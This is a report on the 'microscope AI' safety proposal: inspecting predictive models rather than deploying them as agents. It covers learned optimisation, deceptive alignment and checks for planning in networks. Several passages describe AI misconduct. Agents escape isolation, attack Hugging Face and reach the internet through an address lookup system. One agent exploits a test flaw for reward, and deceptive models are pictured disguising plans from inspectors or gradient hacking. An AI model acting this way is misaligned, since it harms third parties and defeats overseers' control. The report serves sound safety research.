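# Microscope AI: inspecting trained models instead of deploying them as agents

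## What the proposal is and the terms it needs

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting useful knowledge out of a powerful machine-learning model without letting the model act. Developers train the model on data, give it no users or tasks, and examine its internal workings to find out what it has learned. People, rather than the model, then act on the findings. The idea comes from researchers around Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, set it out as a safety strategy. His *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives the two-step version that most later discussion goes back to.

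### Networks, predictors and agents

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. An input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer produces the output. The adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters, and after training they stay the same for every input. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they depend on the input. A neuron is one unit in a layer and has one activation.

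Developers choose a training objective, which is a formula for how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and an automatic procedure makes small adjustments to the weights over many examples to reduce that gap. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, describe a small model that draws letters. It turns 40 numbers into the 64 by 64 pixels of a character (4,096 values), and it was trained on more than 50,000 fonts from the web. To make a font bolder, the user averages the 40 numbers over some bold fonts and over some ordinary ones, subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one, and adds a little of the difference to the font's own 40 numbers.

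When the model makes a capital A bolder, it moves the bar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This keeps the hole in the letter open, whereas a crude program that thickened every stroke would soon fill it in. Professional type designers do the same as the model to keep the letter legible. The model learned this rule from fonts during training, without a programmer writing it in. The rule is stored in the model's weights, and Carter and Nielsen call it "merely implicit" there. Microscope AI is a plan for making such implicit knowledge explicit in subjects where people do not already have it.

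The bolding trick also shows what researchers mean by a feature, which is a property of the input that a network represents. Boldness here is a direction, meaning a fixed set of amounts, one for each of the 40 numbers, that makes almost any font heavier when added. Features inside larger networks are often directions too, in the space of a layer's activations. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah (2015) explains why the inner layers are worth looking at. In a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, each image is a list of 784 numbers, and in that raw form the ten digits are poorly separated. A network trained to tell them apart separates them much more cleanly after a single inner layer of a hundred neurons. Each layer's version of the data is called a representation, and later representations tend to be easier for people to understand than the original data.

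A predictive model is a network whose training objective concerns only data, such as the next word of a text or the measured property of a molecule. Training does not reward it for what happens in the world after it gives its output. An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions in an environment and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In 2020, Hubinger's example of a predictor was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The players in OpenAI's simulated game of hide and seek were agents. The same kind of network can be trained as either. Chatbots usually start as next-word predictors and are then trained further with rewards, so they are no longer pure predictors in the sense the proposal needs.

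Interpretability tools, which Hubinger calls transparency tools, are methods for finding out what a trained network represents and computes. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveys over 300 works and sorts the methods by the part of the network they examine: weights, neurons, subnetworks, or latent representations (what a whole layer holds at once). To study one neuron, a researcher can search a collection of images for the ones that activate it most, or switch it off and see what the network then gets wrong. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a label for such a neuron is likely to be wrong or incomplete.

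### The two steps

The proposal runs as follows in Hubinger's version:

1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use transparency tools to verify that the model is not performing any optimisation.
2. Use transparency tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and use that understanding to guide human decisions.

Training is itself a kind of optimisation, in which the developers' procedure searches for weights that score well. The proposal accepts this. Hubinger wants to rule out a second search, inside the trained network, that compares possible plans or answers against an objective of its own. The literature calls this learned optimisation, or mesa-optimisation. Microscope AI aims for a network without any such search, even one with a harmless objective, and the rule is to halt if the tools detect one.

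So the same tools are used both to extract knowledge from a network and to check whether it is safe, but gaps matter more in the safety check. Recovering half of what a network has learned about proteins is still useful, while a safety check that misses one search process has failed.

Microscope AI aims to give people knowledge good enough to inform important decisions, which they still make themselves. Olah's favourite illustration is Google Translate. A user enters a sentence and receives only a translation. To produce it, the network must have learned a great deal about how the two languages work, but the user sees none of this. The microscope version would be an interface to that linguistic knowledge, so a linguist could learn from it without asking for a translation. Google Translate stands here for a tool or "oracle" AI, a system that people value for its answers.

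Two commenters on the 2019 post that introduced microscope AI to AI safety readers disagreed about how deeply it differs from an oracle. Gurkenglas held that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, while a microscope cannot help but understand. Ofer replied that the microscope model also needs training, perhaps on predicting the next word, and so has as much of an "incentive" to answer well as any oracle. On Ofer's account, the difference lies in what people do with the model after training. That seems right, and it means that a network that learned by playing a game could also serve as a microscope if people stopped having it play and studied its internals. Hubinger's definition is stricter because it requires a predictor from the start.

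### Where the idea came from

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, counts Olah among the first to try to study the insides of neural networks systematically. An early form of the idea behind microscope AI appears in Olah's 2015 essay, which compares pictures of a network's representations to the view through a telescope. The viewer learns something about the telescope, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars", which stand for the data. Olah wrote that understanding a model must imply understanding the data it works on.

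The essay's examples only partly support this. One uses word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a direction, and Olah looked up the words furthest along it. Words about war, leadership and sport ("tactical", "boss", "midfielder") were at the masculine end, and words about childbirth, nursing and romance were at the feminine end. This is a finding about how people write, and Olah warned that a different body of text would give different results.

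The second example is closer to the Google Translate story. A system translated English into French with two networks, one that read the English sentence and one that wrote the French. Olah plotted the first network's representation after it had read the whole sentence. To his surprise, the first word of the sentence dominated the plot. He suggested that this was because the system was about to produce its first French word and so had most use for that information. The finding was about how the network worked, and a linguist would have learned next to nothing from it about English or French.

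Two years later, Carter and Nielsen approached the same theme through interface design. They contrasted "cognitive outsourcing", in which people hand a problem to a machine and take back the answer, with interfaces that change how people think. They also wondered whether someone could discover cubism by exploring a model trained only on pre-cubist paintings, and judged this to be beyond the models of the day.

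Hubinger brought the idea to AI safety on 1 November 2019, posting as evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human breadth of ability.) The post gives Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's beliefs and opens with the disclaimer "I am not Chris Olah". Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments. He gave much of the credit to the community around *Distill*, the online journal he had founded, and singled out Carter and Nielsen as influences on this idea. He credited the term to Nick Cammarata.

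The 2019 version is looser than the 2020 version. It has no step for verifying that the model performs no optimisation, and it allows the insights to inform actions "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way", whereas the 2020 version mentions only human decisions. The second difference matters because an automated system that acts on the microscope's findings is hard to distinguish from an agent with an extra component.

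*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists four uses for interpretability in Olah's order of importance, with microscope AI last.

- **Auditing.** Developers look inside a model before they release it, and if it has learned the wrong thing they throw it away and try again. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, say so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to work out what changed from the insides alone, without looking at the errors.
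- **Deliberate design.** Researchers who understand why their models work could build better ones on purpose, where now they mostly try things and keep what scores well. Olah compares the present state to building bridges by piling up wood: someone who has seen no other method may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge.
- **Feedback on process.** Training could reward or penalise the way a network reached its output as well as the output, much as a teacher asks pupils to show their work. The risk is that the network learns to look right in the interface and goes on as before underneath.
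- **Microscopes instead of agents.** This is the use that later became Hubinger's proposal.

Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, since agents looked stronger by default, and he was relying mostly on the first three uses. He still had some hope that machine learning as a field might turn away from agents, and he expected networks to stay readable up to about human-level ability. "Competitive" has two meanings here, which Hubinger separated the following year. Training competitiveness is whether a group with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build AI this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

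### Inspection instead of deployment

Microscope AI is easy to confuse with auditing, which also involves looking inside a model. In an audit, developers inspect a model they intend to release. If it passes, they deploy it, and its value comes from the work it does. In microscope AI, developers don't release the model after inspecting it, so all of its value has to come from what people learn through the inspection tools. Most current discussion of inspecting AI systems for safety is about audits or monitoring models already in use, whereas this report is about inspection in place of deployment.

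The term is also now used more broadly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a wide-ranging review of the field, uses "microscope AI" for any work that trains a network on a data set and then applies interpretability techniques to learn what patterns it found. This definition does not require that the model stay out of use or that anyone check it for optimisation. One of the review's examples is a project that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters. AlphaZero chooses moves in order to win, so it would not pass as a predictor under Hubinger's first step. Much of the practical record consists of results like this, which are evidence about the second step, reading knowledge from a network.

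A model kept out of deployment is still run on every example in its training data, and it can be run again for inspection. Researchers can examine the weights in a saved file, but activations exist only while the network is processing something. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes them as the combination of neurons firing in response to a particular input. A researcher who wants to see what a language model has learned about enzymes therefore has to feed it text about enzymes and record the activations. The choice of text limits what the researcher can find because, as Räuker and colleagues point out, methods that rely on a set of examples can do no better than the variety of the examples. If the run goes through to the last layer, the model also produces its usual predictions of the next word, but under the proposal no customer receives them and no other machine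 carries them out.

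## Which dangers go away when a model is not allowed to act

Hubinger's version of microscope AI requires that nobody deploys the model and that the model learns only by predicting data. These restrictions block different kinds of harm, and a developer can adopt either without the other. For example, a developer could leave a game-playing program undeployed even though it didn't learn only by prediction, or could sell a pure predictor as a writing aid.

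### Action through tools

An AI agent acts through a program wrapped around the model. The model writes a command, and the program runs it on a computer and returns the result to the model as new input. Developers usually run these commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what they can reach. If the sandbox fails to contain them, the commands can reach other people's machines.

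Microscope AI has no program that executes the model's outputs. If a next-word predictor is continuing an article on network security and the most likely continuation is a working attack command, that command is only written to a log file. This protection holds whatever the model is like inside, even if researchers have misjudged its goals, which makes it the firmest part of the safety argument.

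*Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, considers how information might still leak between a predictor and the computer it runs on. For example, a machine might take longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0. If the network has access to timing information, training will use the difference to improve the network's predictions. Byrnes thought this was harmless and could be fixed with ordinary computer security.

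### Influence through outputs

A system can also do harm through what it tells people. A chatbot that earns reward when users like its answers may learn to flatter them. A microscope has no users to please, but people still act on what it shows. If a biologist starts a drug trial because of a readout, that readout can affect the patients as much as a chatbot's advice could. If microscopes are safer here, it must be because of how the readout is produced.

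In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Byrnes argued that the important safety feature of microscope AI is that the model does not model the downstream consequences of its outputs. The model may contain a great deal of knowledge about consequences in general, for instance that a drug lowers blood pressure or that an insult makes people angry, but it doesn't apply that knowledge to its own output while computing it. Its output therefore cannot depend on a prediction of what a reader will do next, and Byrnes concluded that this rules out manipulation and deceit.

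Agents cannot have this property. In Byrnes's example, a robot cannot vacuum a floor without modelling what its motor settings will do. For oracles the property is optional. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, had in mind an oracle that chooses whichever answer will bring the user's beliefs closer to the truth, which requires predicting the user's reaction. To avoid this, Byrnes thought people should build the user interface separately and keep it out of the training objective. Inspection tools fit that description well. Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from "myopia", his word for a model that does not look beyond its immediate task.

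When a predictor is trained, each update adjusts the weights so that the right answer to one past prediction would have been more likely. What a researcher does months later, after reading the activations, has no effect on that update, so training cannot favour a network whose internals mislead researchers. Byrnes argued that if a forward-looking strategy did arise by chance, later updates would be just as likely to remove it. He was defending an oracle, on the conditions that developers fix the data and its order before training starts and lock the weights when it ends. A microscope can meet both conditions.

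Byrnes later added notes saying he was less confident in this argument and no longer excited about the whole direction. One reason for doubt appears in his follow-up, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), which argues that even a pure predictor can become manipulative in an "interactive environment", where its inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states.

A microscope reads out internal states, so careless use could create such an environment. If researchers publish what they found in one model and then train its successor on text that includes those findings, the readout becomes part of the training input. One such round probably exerts only weak pressure, because the text also contains so much human writing, but a laboratory that retrained a model every night on its own extracted findings would create a tighter feedback loop. Training ten models and keeping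 the one that looks cleanest in the tools would be a more direct mistake. It rewards looking clean, so it carries the same risk as Olah's feedback on process. Byrnes's property can be expected to cover the readout only as long as nobody uses the readout to train or choose the model.

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* states a strict version of the property: if running the model takes a billion low-level instructions, every one of them executes for reasons unrelated to its anticipated effects in the real world. Two models with identical predictions could differ in this property because it concerns their internals. Testing a model's behaviour therefore cannot show whether the model has it, so confirming it depends on the check for learned optimisation in the proposal's first step.

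Byrnes half-joked about protecting the people who inspect a model by burying the computer in an underground bunker, training the model there under encryption, then cutting the power and digging the computer out. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious system with bad goals could leave manipulative booby traps on its hard drive for whoever inspected it. Gurkenglas proposed limiting what the model learns. A model trained only on an abstract game such as Nomic, in which players change the rules as they go, would learn nothing about humans and so could not tailor an attack to them. Byrnes answered that this might be safer but would be far less useful, since the model would not learn what causes Alzheimer's disease.

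This trade-off is less severe than the two extremes suggest. A model trained only on measurements of proteins has almost no information about its readers, but biologists could still learn from it. The worry is greatest for a model trained on all human writing, which includes a great deal about how people respond to what they read.

Byrnes also hoped that the tools would show how features relate to each other, and he imagined an interface for searching through causal pathways to find ones with a desired result. Such a search would be very useful, but it would also be a form of planning. Search code that people wrote and can read is less worrying than a search that arose inside a network. But someone who carries out the resulting plan without understanding it is close to operating an agent by hand.

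### Reward for consequences during training

Ofer, the commenter who held that a microscope differs from an oracle only in its use after training, asked Olah whether the proposal assumed that agents from reinforcement learning are generally more dangerous than models that learn from data alone. Olah said yes, and that such agents have "a much wider range of accident concerns". Ofer reached a similar rule for a different reason, concluding that people should build microscopes only with safe training procedures. If only the later use makes something a microscope, the label doesn't guarantee anything about its training.

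The training method matters even for a model that people only inspect, partly because it affects what ends up in the weights. In reinforcement learning, as Byrnes describes it, developers take a model of the world, attach an output channel that reaches into the world, and optimise the two together. Predictive training produces something closer to a bare world model. An agent has had to learn what its outputs bring about, so it lacks the property that Byrnes valued even before anyone inspects it. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* adds that more agent-like set-ups seem much more prone to learned optimisation.

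Rewarding a model for results also reinforces whatever behavior produced them, including cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in training that was asked to recreate a software package. The agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface, got the original code, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

The other reason is that an agent has to act in order to learn. A chess program's actions are moves on a simulated board, which pose little danger. A general-purpose agent may learn by running commands on networked computers, which is dangerous from the first training run.

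### Harm before release

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are cases of this. In July the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including an unreleased research model, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR judged that the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the automatic scorer worked. According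 to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The problems began during training. OpenAI dates the first stray message in the package store to a training run on 12 May, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. During one run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe off-limits systems became more frequent, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what the model did in July.

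The second incident, on 20 September, took place entirely within a training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on it. An agent had to identify the writer of a blog post using a stored copy of the web, with no live internet. When its searches failed, it discovered that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside, and it used that system to send questions to a public chatbot. It tested the route by asking for the capital of France, got the answer, and sent 18 more questions. A person stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI noted that its reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly, which was evidently not enough to prevent it.

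Neither incident would have happened with a predictor that had no tools. It would have had no score to maximize, and because nothing would have executed its outputs, it could not have written to a package store or exploited an address system.

Keeping an agent off the market would have helped much less. The public had no access to the research model behind most of the July attack. If OpenAI had wanted that model only for study, it could have skipped the hacking tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have happened. But the events of May happened during training, so they would have occurred anyway. Likewise, a laboratory that trained the search agent involved on 20 September only to inspect it would have run the same risk. These cases support restricting models to predictive training more than they support inspection itself.

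Deployment has to include internal use, because a laboratory that withholds a model from customers but lets it work for employees is still running an agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access to a long-running model after limited use by its own staff revealed kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

### Scale

Agents are easy to copy, and people cannot watch all the copies. METR writes that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI's security monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents set up their main message board and three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. An internal team had seen some of the earlier message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance.

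With microscope AI, a finding has no effect until a person reads it and decides to use it. Mistakes therefore spread no faster than people can spread them. That is still fast when a wrong finding is popular, but it leaves time for somebody to object.

People read slowly, and they will want help. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to go through. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Those transcripts were largely in words, whereas a large model's activations are numbers in far greater quantity, so it's hard to see how people would get through them without automated readers. An automated reader needs only narrow permissions, such as permission to look at activations and write notes, which limits what it can do through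 tools. But its notes would still reach the people who make decisions, so the same question about influence applies to the reader as to the model being inspected.

### Misuse, theft and later conversion

Inspection does nothing to stop people from misusing what they find, and it may make misuse easier. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, which offers some imperfect protection. A pure predictor has had no such training, and a researcher who reads its representations isn't making requests it could refuse. If a model has learned how to make a pathogen more contagious, a good enough microscope will show that to anyone who uses it. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* includes among its open questions whether training data contains dangerous material that developers should censor. Censoring it would help, but it would also make the microscope less useful, because the same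 biology often serves medicine.

Using a model only for inspection has mixed effects on the risk of theft. The model has no customers, so it needs no public interface, and its owner can keep it on a machine with no network connection. But inspection requires access to the weights and activations, whereas a chatbot's users see only text. If linguists, chemists and doctors are to learn from the model, either many people get that access or a small group of specialists inspects it for them. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and announced tighter control over access to weights generally. A microscope AI lab would need the same control over access while trying to share what it finds.

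A thief, a later owner, or the same laboratory under new management could also turn the model into an agent. Developers already turn predictors into chatbots by training them further, and building the predictor is the first and usually the most expensive step. Anyone who has the weights can skip that step, and nothing in the weights prevents further training. Developers with good intentions might also be tempted. Byrnes's list of open questions includes whether developers could add some reinforcement learning to give the world model a better interface, and whether they could safely give the system a two-way internet connection.

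The rule against acting therefore works only if whoever holds the weights keeps to it for as long as the file exists. Deleting every copy after the study would prevent later theft or conversion into an agent, but it would also destroy anything in the model that nobody had yet managed to read.

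## Checking that a predictive model is not itself searching for plans

A model trained only to predict may still learn to search for plans. Training keeps whatever weights give good predictions, and searching is sometimes a good way to predict. For example, if the data include games between strong chess players, a network that can work out good moves will predict those games better than one that can't, so training may produce a small chess engine inside the network.

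A search like this has an objective that nobody chose. Developers know only that a model with that objective made good predictions on the training data. The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which a model with other goals predicts well as a means of achieving them, so testing its behaviour would not expose it.

Hubinger's rule of halting at any optimisation is strict, but it spares inspectors from working out what a hidden objective is and whether it will stay the same. After a halt, developers would presumably discard the model and change something, such as the data or the size of the network, because restarting with the same set-up would leave the same pressure towards search.

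### World models that seem to need a search

The rule assumes that people can tell modelling from optimising, but Hubinger calls it an open question whether a sensible distinction exists. If a model can identify the best action for an agent in some situation, it seems that the model must have compared the actions somehow. This problem comes up constantly with data about people, because knowing what people want and how they could get it helps to predict what price a shop will charge or which treatment a doctor will pick.

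Hubinger lists three ways to avoid this problem. One is to rule out queries about best actions, perhaps by training only on data without agents, but that would exclude most of economics and history. It might not even remove optimisation. A protein chain tends to settle into a low-energy shape, and a network could predict that shape by improving a guess step by step, which is optimisation in the mathematical sense, though a harmless kind.

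The model could also estimate the answers without searching. A chess player who recognises a knight fork by its shape can find a good move without thinking ahead, and a network could hold thousands of such rules of thumb. These rules would be less reliable in situations unlike the training data, which are often the ones people most want to understand.

The remaining option is to make these queries safe in some other way, for example by allowing the search and showing that it is harmless. This is probably the most realistic choice for a model trained on human writing, but it gives up the main advantage of the strict rule, because inspectors would again have to find out what the search is for.

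For a fuller treatment, Hubinger refers readers to Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019). When people's beliefs don't match the world, they normally change their beliefs. Demski asks how a learning process can improve accuracy only by changing its predictions, when changing the world to fit them would score just as well.

Demski answers, much as Byrnes does in his argument about updates, that predictive training scores one question at a time. If a network gave a slightly wrong answer to one question to make the next one easier, the first update would penalise that answer. The second would reward whichever parts of the network answered the easier question, and those need not be the parts that made it easier. Demski compares parts that are rewarded without having helped to parasites, and expects them to crowd out the manipulation. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, explicitly gives earlier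 steps credit for later rewards.

Demski warns that this is not a direct argument against a search arising inside the network. Once a search exists, simpler parts of the network may be unable to copy its strategy, in which case every update strengthens the search. The search could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having a long-term objective.

In the comments, Wei Dai described a network whose objective is to lower the number in the computer's memory that records its prediction error. It would answer almost every question well until it became capable enough to produce an output that exploited a flaw in the surrounding code and overwrote the number. Another commenter thought training was more likely to produce simple objectives, just as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a concern for spreading their DNA. Dai's scenario would require a very capable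 search with an unusual objective, but microscope AI doesn't strictly exclude it, since some code still has to receive the model's outputs, even if it only logs them.

### Could perfect prediction produce a planner?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the most accurate predictor imaginable might contain hostile planners. His argument concerns an idealised method of prediction called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. The method gives every possible computer program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data so far. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

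Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a plain version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The weights depend on a program's length and ignore its running time, so a very short program that simulates a whole universe can carry a lot of weight. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings want influence outside their own universe. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their behaviour affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior.
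3. They work out where a short program would be most likely to read its output from their universe. There they write accurate forecasts of what the users of the prior will observe. Their program keeps matching the data, so it survives while less accurate programs drop out.
4. When the users face an important decision, the beings change the forecast to steer it.

Xu argues that turning hostile takes no extra code, because the change of behaviour comes from the beings' own reasoning. On this argument, a program that turns hostile need not be longer than one that stays honest, and so need not have less weight.

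A program that simulates our universe honestly would still compete with theirs, but it also needs many bits to specify which spot in the universe the data come from. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, points out that beings who care only about influencing decision-makers can leave out much of this specification, because they need to consider only places with life.

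The usual reply is that the universal prior can't be computed, because that would mean running every program, including those that never finish. Hubinger accepts that the argument depends on using the universal prior itself, and that practical approximations could be completely fine.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, takes the reply further. The beings live inside a computer program, so they can't compute the universal prior either, or simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can study people who use a practical approximation. But practical methods favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that has to simulate galaxies before it predicts anything is extremely slow. On this view, the beings can influence a method that they can't reason about, and can reason about methods that they can't influence.

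A commenter objected that influence doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the whole government. The commenter added that real learning methods waste computation, so more efficient predictors could arise inside them.

Wyeth, who had earlier rejected Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign, came to think that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". That conclusion seems right for microscope AI, because a network with a fixed number of layers can't simulate a universe in which life evolves.

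A smaller point from the debate does apply to real networks. A commenter on Wyeth's post described a computable version of the method. It is limited to programs below a certain length and running time, and its total prediction error has a known upper bound. Another commenter replied that a hostile program could save its few errors for a moment that mattered. Similarly, we can infer little from a trained network's excellent average accuracy about what it will do on one rare input, so we still need to inspect its internals even if its accuracy improves.

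### Look-ahead in trained networks

Researchers who looked inside trained networks have found computation that resembles planning. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The full engine combines this network with a hand-written search program, which they removed. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and for a given position it gives a probability for each legal move in a single pass. Without the search program, it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Engines of this type train their network to predict which moves the search program will favour, so the network's task is close to Hubinger's query about an agent's best action.

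The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles. They dropped those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. Each has one winning line, consisting of a first move, the opponent's reply, and a follow-up. They then made small changes to each position that altered Leela's top move but barely affected the weaker network. They copied Leela's activations from the altered position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

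Replacing the layer 10 activations of the square where the follow-up would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One number in the network, out of about 1.5 million like it, helps control how much information passes from the landing square of the follow-up to that of the first move. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, could also identify the follow-up with 92% accuracy.

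Both this work and its follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), used a version of Leela that sees only the current position, so the network can't have inferred the future from earlier moves. But the evidence from Jenner and colleagues doesn't show that Leela searches, because they traced only the single best line and a search would compare several. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and don't claim that Leela uses it in every position. Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. According to the subtitle of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), "learned priors override look-ahead" in a chess-playing network.

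The evidence for a full search is better in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a planning program or a built-in model of the game. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

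Each level had an eight-by-eight grid and four boxes. For each square, probes were trained to predict from the agent's activations whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own steps. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used the activations for a single square, yet these probes did far better than ones trained on the visible board.

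The readings, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels the agent began with an appealing route, dropped it as impossible and built a longer one. It extended several paths at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the researchers compare this to a known search method. They could also change the agent's behaviour by altering these internal plans. This result is much closer than the chess result to what Hubinger wants to exclude. But the agent learned from rewards, so the result doesn't show that predictive training produces the same thing.

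Language models are closer to pure predictors. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude chooses rhyme words before writing the line that will contain them. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and Claude's representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". Claude has also been trained as a chatbot, but next-word prediction alone would encourage this ability, because poets choose their rhymes in advance and a model that guesses the planned word will better predict the words leading up to it.

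Leela's network looks ahead to positions on a chessboard, the Sokoban agent to pushes on a grid, and Claude to words that could end a line. These are all steps within a task. None of these findings shows a network pursuing a goal in the world outside its task, such as staying in use or influencing the people who study it. To pursue such a goal, a network would need options that include ways of affecting the world and an objective that concerns the results.

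Hubinger's rule, read literally, would halt training in all these cases. It would probably also halt the training of any predictor good enough at human text to be worth studying, because such text is full of people's plans. A workable rule would have to allow some searches and forbid others. Inspectors could look at what a search chooses between and whether its objective changes with the input. If a model predicts chess players by working out a good move for each one, its objective changes with the player. An objective that stayed the same across chess games, recipes and legal contracts would be far more worrying. Inspectors would also want to know whether the search takes account of the effects of the model's own output, which Byrnes's safety property excludes.

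### Finding a search and ruling one out

Chess and Sokoban were favourable settings for finding planning inside a model. People know how to write chess engines, so Jenner and colleagues knew what kind of reasoning to expect, and they knew where to look for it because Leela's activations are organised by square. Bush and colleagues decided in advance which facts a Sokoban planner would need to represent. A model trained on biology papers or company accounts has no equivalent of the board's squares, and nobody knows in advance what its plans would look like.

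If a probe finds a plan and altering that plan changes the network's behaviour, this is good evidence of planning. Finding nothing doesn't rule planning out, because the network may represent the plan in a form the probe can't detect, or plan only on inputs nobody tried. To show that a network does no search, researchers would need an exact definition of search and an account of everything the network computes on every possible input. No current interpretability tool provides such an account for a network large enough to be useful as a microscope.

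Developers can design a network to limit how much it can search. A network that makes one pass through 15 layers has only 15 sequential stages of computation, so it can't carry out a long chain of reasoning in that pass. This limit is weaker when a network feeds its results back into itself. The Sokoban agent repeats its computation three times before every move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next, and a language model takes the text it has already generated as input. Even without such feedback, a shallow network could examine many short plans in parallel.

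When discussing another proposal, Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as myopia, which means that the model does not look beyond its immediate task. Myopia might be easier to verify than the absence of all search, and a myopic model could still plan rhymes. But Demski's warning implies that inspectors couldn't confirm myopia just by seeing short-sighted answers. They would still have to understand how the model produces them.

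These checks assume the model is not working against the inspectors. Hubinger thinks checks on a finished model are unlikely to catch deception, because it could be very difficult to build tools that work on a model that is trying to fool them. A deceptive model might disguise its reasoning, for instance by spreading a plan across activations that look like ordinary knowledge. It can't edit its own weights directly, so it would have to influence how training changes them, which researchers call gradient hacking. It would also need some idea of how people inspect models, which a model trained on the web could get from research papers.

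Inspectors therefore have the best chance early in training, before a model is capable of hiding anything. Hubinger notes that the approach faces a serious problem if a model can start optimising and become deceptive before the tools detect it. Developers could include the check in the training objective, so that every update pushes the model away from deception, but the model may then learn only to pass the check, a risk that Olah's feedback on process shares. Under the halting rule, the check doesn't influence the weight updates, which avoids most of this danger as long as developers don't keep restarting training until a model passes.

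Frequent inspection takes a lot of work, so a warning sign that is easy to measure would help. Bush and colleagues found that the Sokoban agent began to form internal plans at about the same point in training as it began to play better when given extra computing time. Developers could test for this improvement throughout training and inspect the network closely when it appears. The test would work best on networks that can repeat their computation, and a model that was already deceptive could avoid showing any improvement.

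## How knowledge is read out of a trained network

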